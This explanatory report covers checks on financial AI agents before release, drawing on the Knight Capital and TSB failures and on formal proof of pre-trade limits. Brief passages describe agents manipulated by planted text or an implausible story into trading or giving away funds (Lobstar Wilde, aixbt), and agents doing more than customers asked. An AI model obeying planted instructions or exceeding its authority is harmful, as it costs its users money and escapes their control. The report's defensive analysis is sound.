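# Verifying and validating AI agents in finance before they are deployed

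## Financial AI agents and what it means to check them

A financial AI agent is an AI system that, with limited human involvement, plans financial tasks such as placing orders or making payments and carries them out through tools. Banks, brokers and payment firms have used language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to summarise documents and answer questions. Some firms now connect these models to trading systems, customer accounts and case files. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, expects firms and consumers to delegate more of their decisions to such systems. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes a shift from occasional financial activity led by people to continuous services that run on delegated authority.

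A firm needs evidence about an agent before giving it the authority to act. An employee can discard a bad summary after reading it, but a payment that has left the account is much harder to get back, as is the money lost on a share order that should never have gone to the market.

### The parts of an agent

A financial AI agent is built around a language model. The model takes in text (the instruction, some data, the results of earlier steps) and produces text, part of which may be a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a price, opens a client's file or submits an order. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request, until the task ends. Memory is whatever the system stores between steps or days, such as a note that a client does not want tobacco companies. Permissions are the credentials and limits that determine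 which tools the agent can use and for how much money. Many systems also link several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) lists six components of a financial agent: the language model, the agent that pursues the goal, its tool calls, the handoffs between agents, the orchestration and the execution trace. Orchestration determines which agents act, in what order and on what information. The execution trace records how an action came about. Han treats orchestration as a hidden layer of policy, because a firm that rearranges its agents can change what they do with money without changing the model.

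Engineers often call everything around the model the harness. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms that use advanced models for cyber defence report that the value they get depends less on the model than on the harness. Cyber defence is a different job from trading, but a bank that has tested a language model on its own has likewise tested only one component of the system it is about to release.

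A credit scorecard is much easier to check than an AI agent. It takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and repayment history, and returns a number that a person or a simple rule turns into a decision. A validator can run it on thousands of old applications, compare the predicted defaults with the real ones, and rerun any single case. Asaad (2026) argues in *Evolution of Financial AI* that a gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, may score applicants better than a language model. A lender could therefore let the agent collect the documents and use a conventional model for the scoring, which would leave less to check.

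A fixed trading algorithm resembles an agent in that it acts without waiting for a person, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote. If the rule is to split an order for 100,000 shares into 200 equal pieces over the day, a reader of the code can work out every order it could send. Such an algorithm can still be unsafe, as the market maker Knight Capital discovered in 2012. An agent, by contrast, chooses its steps while it runs. The same instruction can lead to a different sequence of tool calls on a different day, and the inputs include free text such as news and emails, so nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet.

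### What agents do, and with how much authority

In trading, an agent may rebalance a portfolio and execute the trades within a mandate. In payments, it may pay a merchant from a digital wallet that it controls. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes the regulator asking firms that receive such payments to consider whether they should accept them. In credit, an agent may retrieve an applicant's file, price the risk and issue the terms of a loan. In anti-money-laundering work, an agent may review alerts about suspicious transactions and either close each case or escalate it.

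Agents can do all of these jobs with more or less autonomy. Han distinguishes four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. A credit agent at the lowest level summarises a file for a human underwriter. At the highest level it approves, refuses or prices the loan, and the bank may have to explain a refusal to an examiner six months later. The bank needs to know more about the language model at the highest level, even though the model can be identical in both cases.

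The most detailed recent figures on how firms use this authority come from the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey that the central bank and the FCA have run together. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the results for agents, which rest on the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one type of use:

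| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the survey describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Still, some very large institutions outside the sample also seem cautious. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

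Global surveys give lower figures for adoption. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, of whom 29 percentage points were still piloting it and 23 had gone further. Adoption was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 41% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries said their banks used agentic AI. The software vendors SAS and Microsoft took part in that research, and SAS sells risk and compliance products, so the survey's figures on gaps in governance deserve some caution.

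CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The 93% appears to conflict with the 2% in the UK survey. Different samples could explain some of the gap, but differences in what counts as "autonomy" probably explain more. The UK survey divides autonomy into levels. A looser question would also include firms whose agents act within predefined rules, and perhaps those whose agents need approval for only some actions.

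On either count, firms have far more experience with agents that give advice than with agents that move money autonomously. A bank that wants to deploy an agent that moves money autonomously cannot rely on a long operating record, either its own or another firm's.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do and must never do. Validation means checking that the system and its specification serve their intended purpose in real use.

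Suppose a broker builds an agent to rebalance a client's portfolio. The client has chosen a target mix of shares, and when price changes move the portfolio away from that mix, the agent places orders to bring it back. The client owns the shares outright, with no borrowing or short selling. Total exposure must not exceed $1,000,000.

Even this one limit takes some care to write down. Let exposure be the market value of the shares held plus the value of buy orders that the market has not yet filled:

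exposure = value of shares held + value of open buy orders

The rule for a new buy order is then:

exposure + value of the new order ≤ $1,000,000

If the client holds $940,000 in shares and has $30,000 in open buy orders, exposure is $970,000. The agent may place an order for $25,000, which brings the total to $995,000, but not one for $40,000, which would bring it to $1,010,000. If the programmer forgot to include open orders, the code would calculate $980,000 in the second case and let the order through, a mistake that verification should catch.

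A price rise can also put the portfolio over the limit without any action by the agent. For example, shares worth $990,000 are worth $1,009,800 after a 2% rise. The broker therefore has to decide whether the limit means "never above $1,000,000" or "no order may take exposure above $1,000,000". Here the broker chooses the second meaning and enforces it with a pre-trade check, a program outside the agent that accepts or rejects each order before it reaches the market.

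Now suppose the client is retired and will need most of the money within two years. The agent puts $900,000 into shares of five small, volatile companies. Its arithmetic is right and each order is within the exposure limit, so it passes verification on that limit. It fails validation because the portfolio is unsuitable for the client.

Adding a rule that no company may make up more than 10% of the portfolio, for instance, would help, but the agent could still satisfy every rule by buying shares in ten volatile companies in the same industry, whose prices tend to fall together. Somebody who understands the client's needs has to judge whether the rules capture them, which is why validation covers the specification as well as the system. An agent can also serve the client well enough and still fail verification, as it would if it chose sensible shares but briefly took exposure to $1,010,000.

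In a comparable case from lending, Han experimented with real credit applications and found that an agent system could reproduce its decisions perfectly even though it had lost the ability to tell applicants apart. Such a system would pass a specification that required only consistency, but it would be useless to a lender.

*Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance*, a Bank of England staff working paper by Bakkar, Chakraborty, Jung and colleagues (2021), draws the boundary differently. It uses "software validation" for everything done to make sure that software works robustly and as intended. But it separates technology risk, where the software does not work as intended, from model risk, which includes cases where a model works as designed but does not produce the intended outcome. The retired client's portfolio is an example of model risk in this sense.

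They also argue that AI makes it impossible to treat these risks separately from each other or from the risk of faulty data. In conventional software, an engineer can compare the code with a written design. In a trained model, the data shape the behaviour, and there may be no design document explaining why the model ranks one share above another. The paper predates the current generation of agents, but its argument applies at least as strongly to them. Verification will therefore probably work best on the parts of an agent that somebody wrote down, such as its permissions and the pre-trade check, while the choice of shares is mostly a matter for validation.

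### Systems that change after release

Both kinds of checking rely on the system in use being the one the firm examined. An adaptive learner is a system whose behaviour changes after release, through retraining, stored memory or feedback from its own actions. An agent's behaviour can change because of the firm, a supplier, or the agent's own memory and surroundings.

The firm may retrain the model on newer data. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, Han found that a routine refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal. In the survey that IT-Online reports, 36% of banks said they continuously retrain or update their AI models.

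A supplier may change the model instead, which matters because most firms do not train their own. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on external models. A firm can ask for a fixed version, but Han argues that this does not preserve everything else the supplier runs around a hosted model. The Legal 500 reports that 81% of UK respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contractual arrangements for their most important third-party systems. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists model updates among the points that now get more attention in contracts.

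The last route needs no new model. If the client praises a purchase of semiconductor shares and the portfolio agent stores a note about it, that note may still be tilting each rebalance towards the same industry months later. The agent's surroundings can also change. A data provider might start quoting a London share in pence instead of pounds, and the agent would then misjudge its value by a factor of 100. This is not learning in any useful sense, since an agent with no memory and a frozen model would make the same error, but the old test results would still mislead the firm.

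A firm knows when it does its own retraining and can repeat its tests that day. A supplier may notify the firm of an update, or the firm may find out only when the results look different. Nobody announces a new entry in an agent's memory. Firms can catch unannounced changes only by monitoring the agent in use, and DIGIT reports that only around half of the UK respondents had ongoing monitoring.

Before release, then, a firm has to ask several different questions about the same agent, and different kinds of evidence answer them.

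| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | The question for the portfolio agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past failures | How have similar systems gone wrong, and what would have stopped them? | Could a faulty update send the same order hundreds of times? |
| Formal proof | Does a stated condition hold in every case that the mathematical description covers? | Can any sequence of orders get past the pre-trade check and exceed $1,000,000? |
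| Backtest (a trial on past market data) | How would the strategy have performed in conditions that have already occurred? | Would it have kept the portfolio near its target mix, after trading costs? |
| Sandbox test (a trial in an isolated copy of the working environment) | What does the agent do when its data are wrong or somebody tries to mislead it? | Will it buy a share because a planted sentence in a news article tells it to? |
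| Simulated market | What happens when the agent's orders move prices and other traders adapt? | Do many such agents end up selling the same shares at once? |
| Live trial | Does the agent work on current data, and then with small amounts of real money? | Do its orders fill at the prices that the earlier tests assumed? |

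## What past failures show about releasing systems too early

Regulators have published detailed accounts of two financial systems that failed on release, an order router at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 and a new banking platform at the British bank TSB in 2018. Both systems acted on customers' instructions without a person approving each step, though neither was an AI agent. The accounts record which checks the firms did, which they skipped, and what the skipped checks would probably have found.

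### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2011 and 2012 Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the failure to an old SMARS function called Power Peg. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

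When Knight still used Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was full if anything switched it on.

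In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes/no marker on each order. "Yes" assigned an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but switched on Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight installed the new code over several days from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

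At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer had ordered 1,000 shares and the router was buying them in lots of 100, the seven servers would have stopped after ten lots, but the eighth would have kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but this information never reached SMARS.

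Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to order entry, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when volumes were high. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders with the flag then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

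While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports four million orders, but the SEC counted 4 million completed trades and said only that there were "millions" of orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

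The SEC named three steps that could have prevented or exposed the failure: retesting Power Peg in 2005, checking the installation a second time, and monitoring the emails properly. The other checks below are inferences from its findings.

| Fault | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg | Send a test order for 1,000 shares after the change and confirm that the router stops at 1,000 |
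| A technician missed the eighth server | Have a second technician, or a program, compare the software on all eight servers |
| The same flag had two meanings | Send a flagged test order through every server in an isolated copy of the system |
| Staff ignored 97 emails | Introduce a known fault in a rehearsal and confirm that the warning reaches somebody who can stop the system |
| The position limit did not block orders | Push a test account over its limit and confirm that a pre-trade check rejects the next order |
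| Removing the new code spread the fault | Rehearse the removal on the isolated copy |

The new code worked on the seven healthy servers, so a test of that code alone would have passed. The fault came from combining new code, old code and a flag that both could read, and it existed only in Knight's actual server setup. A firm could miss a similar fault if it tests an agent with different tools and permissions from those the agent will have in use.

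Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before. Its compliance department listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so in this report's terms Knight verified its controls without validating them. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these left out orders that the market had not yet filled, the same omission as in the portfolio example above.

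### TSB, April 2018

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, TSB moved most of its operations and the data of about 5 million customers. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not log in, make payments or get through by telephone.

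TSB's functional tests checked whether the platform did what it should, such as making a payment, and its non-functional tests checked how well it did so under load, for instance when many customers logged in at once. TSB had planned to finish the functional tests first and then rerun them to make sure later changes had not broken anything. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), the tests ran late, so TSB ran different types in parallel and dropped the separate phase for reruns. When tests run in parallel, fixing a payment fault may invalidate a load test that the system has already passed.

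TSB had some warning that its timetable was too short. In September 2017 a consultancy projected, from the pace of the previous five months, that user acceptance tests would take another 33 weeks, or 23 weeks if TSB cut them to 38,848 cases. In October TSB adopted a plan with 39,278 cases and allowed about ten weeks, until the end of the year, for most of them. The tests finished the following April.

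The most instructive gap was in load testing, where TSB agreed to test only one of the new platform's two data centres, although the two were meant to share the work. TSB had no separate copy of the platform on which to test both under load, so it would have had to use the live one, which was already running some services, including cash machines. The test would have put the cash machines out of action for three to four hours. TSB's supplier SABIS, a Sabadell subsidiary, proposed testing one centre instead. The reasoning was that if one centre could carry the load, two would carry it easily.

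This reasoning was sensible for capacity, but the fault was in how requests were routed. When a customer logged in, one data centre held the record of her session, and her later requests needed to go to the same centre. A configuration error sent some of them to the other centre, which had no record of her, so she saw a message that her session had expired. The fault could not appear in testing because only one data centre was tested. The FCA concluded that testing both would probably have revealed it.

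TSB's managers regarded the choice as purely technical. They made it informally, did not document it and did not report it to the board as a risk. The board received a 972-page memo supporting the migration, and testing ended only the day before the board met. Nine days after deciding to draw up a new plan, and before finishing it, TSB had also announced publicly that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018.

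TSB also relied on suppliers whose work it had not checked. SABIS used 85 other companies, and shortly before the migration, with some tests still unfinished, it wrote TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, describes the letter and the confirmations behind it as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". Firms that buy in a language model face a similar temptation, because it is much easier to get a vendor's statement that the model is ready for financial work than to test it.

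TSB's services did not fully return to normal until 10 December 2018. By April 2019 the bank had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators later fined it a total of £48.65 million.

### Losses caused by AI agents

Few losses from AI agents in finance in 2025 and 2026 are on the public record, and the clearest case comes from cryptocurrency, not a bank. On 22 February 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde gave away all the cryptocurrency it held. According to Finder's *What happens to your money*, an OpenAI employee had built it days earlier, given it $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes". A user on X had asked it for a small sum, claiming that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster.

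According to SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, the agent sent more than 52 million tokens instead of 52,439. The tokens were worth around $250,000, though estimates vary, and nobody could cancel the transfer. The recipient got much less because few people wanted to buy the tokens. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) puts the amount he converted in the tens of thousands of euros.

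SMARTmania attributes the amount to a technical error, while Infobae also emphasises that the agent did not question an implausible story. A cap on transfers would have limited the loss in either case, but Infobae found that the agent had none. "Make no mistakes" is also useless as a specification because, unlike "No transfer above $500 without approval", it gives a tester no condition to check.

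The cause of another loss is in dispute. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that a crypto trading agent sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. A post on the agent's account said it had been "baited", which would suggest that someone manipulated the model. A member of the team behind it blamed an intruder who had got into a control dashboard and queued two malicious replies. If the team is right, no test of the model's judgement would have prevented the loss, but a test of who could reach the dashboard might have. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without the agent's execution trace.

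Large US banks have found AI agents in customers' accounts apparently doing more than the customers had asked, according to an Axios report cited in TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*. The reports do not establish any financial losses.

The short list of known failures is weak evidence that agents are safe. Few firms in the UK survey gave agents broad autonomy, so there have been few opportunities for large losses. Banks also have little reason to publish errors they caught and fixed. The crypto cases became known partly because the agents acted in public.

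### Whether to require evidence before release

The main argument for requiring evidence before release is that automated systems can do damage faster than people can stop them. Knight accumulated unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, if a manager had needed ten minutes to understand the screen and find someone with the authority to disconnect the router, another $1.5 billion of positions would have built up. Human supervision after release would not have helped much unless Knight had already decided who would act and on what signal.

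Financial actions are also hard to reverse. Knight had to get rid of its positions at a loss, and TSB could not realistically return to Lloyds' systems once it had moved the data. Removing new software may not restore the previous state either. Knight's attempt to remove its new software spread the fault. The Bank of England staff paper on software validation describes another case from 2012, in which a UK bank withdrew an upgrade and the earlier software proved incompatible with the upgraded version. That incident affected about 6.5 million customers.

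One fault can affect many accounts at once. TSB's migration disrupted all 550 of its branches. A careless adviser harms their own clients, but if a broker uses one agent for 50,000 portfolios and it misreads pence as pounds, the error could affect all of them.

Firms also share suppliers, so a fault could spread beyond one firm. The FCA's *Implementing technology change*, which reviewed technology changes at a sample of financial firms, found that most did not effectively track changes made by third parties. Failures at third parties accounted for 18% of the incidents that regulated firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and changes the third parties made caused 22% of those failures. If several brokers built agents on the same hosted model, one update to that model might change all of the agents. The faults at Knight and TSB, by contrast, each began and stayed inside one firm's systems, though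 Knight's trades did affect other investors. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half of the trading volume while prices moved by more than 10%.

Opponents of such a requirement can accept all of this and still argue that it puts the effort in the wrong place, because tests cannot reproduce real use. When TSB's app failed, more customers turned to the telephone lines and branches than some of these services had been designed to handle, and few testers would have written a script for that. An agent that reads news and emails will meet situations even further from anything in its tests. The FCA's review partly supports this argument. Firms generally gave major changes more scrutiny, yet 3.8% of these caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The internal boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Firms that made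 smaller, more frequent releases did better. On this view, requiring a lot of advance evidence would encourage firms to save up their changes for a few large releases, which are the most likely to fail, when they could learn more from many small ones.

Delay also has drawbacks. If a bank spends an extra year testing an agent for fraud alerts, its customers spend that year with the old process and the frauds it misses. Keeping old systems is also risky, as the FCA found that firms with more legacy technology had more trouble with changes. TSB also had a deadline, having learned that it needed to migrate by June 2018 to keep using its own risk models to calculate how much capital it had to hold.

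Firms already pay for their mistakes. A firm knows its own system better than any regulator does, and if it bears the losses, it has good reason to keep testing as long as the tests are worth their cost. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times the $12 million it paid to settle with the SEC. Regulators can also fine individuals. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023). According to the Bank of England, his failings included giving the board assurance about the supplier's readiness without sufficiently considering whether to investigate further.

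The two cases give only limited support to the claim that tests are too unrealistic to help. TSB's testers might not have foreseen the rush to the branches, but the fault that caused it would probably have appeared in a test that TSB had planned and then cut down. Somebody could have found Knight's missing code by comparing eight servers, without a realistic simulation of the stock market. The claim is stronger for the open-ended part of an agent's work, because testers would probably not have thought of a story about an uncle who got tetanus from a lobster. But a cap on transfers works whatever the agent is told, and a tester can check the cap in advance.

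The FCA's figures are also weaker evidence against scrutiny than they look. Major changes are more complex, so they might have failed even more often with less review. Firms that make small, frequent releases may simply have better engineers. Small steps still seem sensible, and staged release, in which a firm increases an agent's money or authority step by step, builds on that idea. The early stages help only if they put the new system to use, though. Knight installed its code over several days, but the stock exchange's programme had not yet started, so the early servers received no orders of the new kind and Knight could learn nothing from them.

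How heavily a firm should weigh a delay depends on the check that causes it. Rechecking Knight's servers would have taken very little time. TSB avoided a few hours without cash machines but then had months of disruption. However, the consultancy projected that completing every acceptance test would take TSB into May 2018, uncomfortably close to the June deadline. A firm can reasonably refuse to wait for every possible test, but TSB's deadline was not evidence that the platform was ready.

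Liability after the event did not make Knight careful enough. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not check more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much. Punishment can also be slow. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB more than four years after the migration. In that time, a firm might replace the model behind an agent several times.

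The argument from liability also assumes that the firm in charge of the system pays for its failures. Finder reviewed the terms for the trading agents that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull offer retail customers, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi likewise hold customers responsible for mistakes by agents the customers let into their accounts. The banks' position is reasonable when the customer chose the agent and the bank had no chance to test it, but it is much harder to justify for a platform that designs or promotes the agent itself. Where such terms are enforceable, the platform has less to lose from a bad release, and customers are poorly placed to test the agent themselves.

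Knight and TSB were both held liable partly for what they had failed to check beforehand, so liability and advance evidence are not really alternatives in these cases. The SEC penalised Knight for lacking the controls that the US market access rule required before orders reached the market, and the UK regulators penalised TSB partly for how it had tested. The cases are therefore a good argument for requiring specific checks on actions that are fast or irreversible, particularly where the checks are cheap. They give much less support to requiring a firm to prove in advance that an agent will behave well in every situation.

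### The releases that nobody writes about

Regulators investigate failures, so their case reports leave out releases that skipped a check, such as a load test, and ran without trouble. Measuring how much a missing check increases risk would require comparing failure rates for releases with and without it, and case reports cover only some of the failures. A defect can also go unnoticed for years. Knight left the broken Power Peg code on its servers from 2005, and nothing switched it on until 2012, so a reviewer in 2010 would have seen five years of apparently safe operation.

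The missing check looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. TSB had hundreds of things to test, whereas the investigators already knew which one had mattered. Their statements about what a test would "likely" have found are informed judgements, because nobody can rerun the migration with the test in place.

The FCA's review is valuable because it also counts the changes that caused no incident. The firms in its sample made over a million technology changes in 2019. The FCA reports that 1.6% caused an incident, although its count of 13,767 incidents implies a slightly lower figure. Only 14% of those incidents affected customers, or roughly two in every thousand changes, which is probably far fewer than a reader who knew only about Knight and TSB would guess. This average hides how severe the worst cases are, since changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers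 but 24% of those that firms classed as highly severe.

These figures cover ordinary technology changes from before firms had today's kind of agents, and there is no good reason to expect agents to fail at the same rate. Calculating a comparable rate for agents would require counting all releases, including the successful ones. Lobstar Wilde is one known failure, but the number of other agents that held money that week without giving it away is unknown.

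## Formal proof and the parts of an agent it can cover

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program, or a precise description of one, has a stated property for every input the description allows. In a financial AI agent, proof works well on the small, exact programs around the language model, such as the pre-trade check, but hardly at all on the model itself.

### How a proof differs from a test

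A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. A pre-trade check that handles 10,000 test orders correctly might still get the next one wrong. Testing can find bugs but cannot guarantee that there are none, as Sarswat and Singh (2019) point out in *Formal verification of trading in financial markets*. A proof covers every possible input. For example, we know that the sum of any two even numbers is even without trying every pair, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) for all whole numbers a and b.

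One tool for formal proof is a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach. An engineer describes the possible states and the steps between them, and gives a condition that must hold in every state reached. The checker follows every step from the starting state, then every step from each new state it finds, until it finds no more. If the condition fails, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure. The number of states grows quickly (30 independent yes/no settings give more than a billion), so engineers usually check a simplified model, and the result holds only for that model.

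A proof assistant, such as Coq or Lean, can handle infinitely many cases, but it needs to be given a proof. The user writes the definitions, the property and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects a faulty proof, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Many proofs use induction, which shows that a condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps.

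An SMT solver, such as Z3, searches for values that satisfy a formula. To prove a rule, an engineer uses the solver to look for a case that breaks it. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rule always holds.

In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) measured how much a proof can add to testing. They trained language models to translate loan covenants (financial conditions a borrower must meet) into formulas. Across three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer on every test case, but the solver Z3 proved that 50 of them (12.6%) differed from the reference formula. Of these 50, 47 applied the covenant before it took effect, which the tests missed because no test case had a date that early.

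Better tests would have caught most of these errors. Hall and Eiers ran 1,000 random cases on each of the 71 formulas that Z3 had proved different, and these tests missed only two of the differences. Proof therefore adds most to testing where failing cases are very rare or an attacker might search for them.

### Proving the exposure limit

In the portfolio example, suppose exposure is $980,000, the limit is $1,000,000 and the agent requests a buy order for $30,000. The pre-trade check calculates that the order would raise exposure to $1,010,000 and rejects it. The check does not use the agent's reason for the purchase, so the result is the same whether that reason is excellent or comes from a planted news story. A proof about the check can therefore assume that the agent may request any order at any time, and it needs no facts about the language model.

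The proof works by induction. Assume for the moment that share prices do not change and that exposure starts within the limit.

| Step | Effect on exposure | Why the limit still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The check accepts a buy order | Rises by the value of the order | The check accepts only if the new total is at most $1,000,000 |
| An open buy order fills | None | The value moves from open orders to shares held |
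| A buy order lapses, or the agent sells shares | Falls | A lower figure cannot break an upper limit |

No step can take exposure above the limit, so no sequence of steps can either. Once prices can move, the proof shows only that no buy order can take exposure above the limit, which is the weaker property the broker chose.

This argument assumes that the check compares and records each order in a single step. Suppose the broker runs two copies of the check for speed, and the agent sends two orders for $15,000 at almost the same moment. Both copies read the current exposure of $980,000, calculate a new total of $995,000 and accept the order. Each copy's arithmetic is correct, but exposure rises to $1,010,000, $10,000 over the limit, because each copy read the exposure before the other had recorded its order.

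A model checker would find this fault quickly. The two copies each read the figure and then record an order, and these four steps can happen in six sequences. In four of the six, both copies read the figure before either records its order. A tester who sends one order at a time would see only the other two.

The proof must therefore cover pending orders, which the check has accepted but the records do not yet show. One fix is to make the check add an order to the exposure figure in the same indivisible step as the comparison. The check then compares the second order against an exposure figure of $995,000 and rejects it.

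Other assumptions need the same care. A market order, which takes whatever price is available, might be estimated at $15,000 and cost $15,600. To prevent this, the broker could accept only orders with a maximum price. The price data must also be right. If a feed quotes prices in the wrong unit, the check could value a $15,000 order at $150 and the proof would still be valid. Every order must also pass through the check. At Knight Capital, orders bypassed the position limit, so a proof that the limit's arithmetic was correct would not have stopped any trades.

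### Verified order matching

Researchers have also applied proof to stock exchanges. Before the market opens, an exchange collects buy orders (bids) and sell orders (asks) and pairs them at a single opening price. Each order has a limit price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. In 2019 Sarswat and Singh defined these ideas in Coq, and knew of no earlier formal treatment of the algorithms that exchanges use. *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2020) formalises the whole matching algorithm for this pre-opening session.

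They gave exact meanings to three words from market rules. A matching is fair if no buyer misses out while a lower bidder trades, and no seller misses out while a seller who asks for more trades. It is uniform if all trades take place at one price, and individually rational if each trade price lies between the buyer's limit and the seller's. For two bids b and b′, fairness means:

if b > b′ and b′ trades, then b trades

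One of their theorems is that any matching can be made fair without losing a trade. The method goes through the matched bids from the highest down and replaces each with the highest bid still available. A higher bidder will accept any price that a lower bidder accepted, so every pair can still trade. A similar procedure then puts the lowest asks first. The proof covers lists of any length, which no set of test orders could do.

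Proofs also show that an exchange sometimes cannot have both a single price and the largest possible number of trades. Suppose two buyers bid $100 and $80, and two sellers ask $90 and $70. Pairing $100 with $90 and $80 with $70 gives two trades, but the first needs a price of at least $90 and the second a price of at most $80. At a single price of $85, only the $100 buyer and the $70 seller can trade. A program may be unable to satisfy all of a regulator's guidelines together, and proofs of this kind show which combinations are possible. Sarswat and Singh proved that the opening-price algorithm produces a fair matching with the most trades possible at a single price.

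The proofs treat an order for 500 shares as 500 orders for one share, and they do not fully cover continuous trading, in which the lists of orders keep changing. The definition of fairness does not rank buyers who bid the same price, so an algorithm could serve the later one first and still count as fair. The proofs apply to functions written in Coq, so an exchange that runs its own program would have to show that the program behaves the same way. Sarswat and Singh cite a regulator's finding of a similar gap at the exchange NYSE Arca, which failed to execute a certain type of order although its own rules required it to.

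A verified exchange would keep the portfolio agent's orders from being matched out of turn, but it would not improve the agent's choice of orders.

### Letting an agent act only with a proof

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, in which an agent can act only if the proof assistant Lean 4 verifies that the proposed action complies with the firm's rules.

A compliance officer writes each rule in English in advance, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic that writes formal proofs, translates the rule into Lean. Aristotle tries to fix any errors Lean finds, and the system stores the version that compiles.

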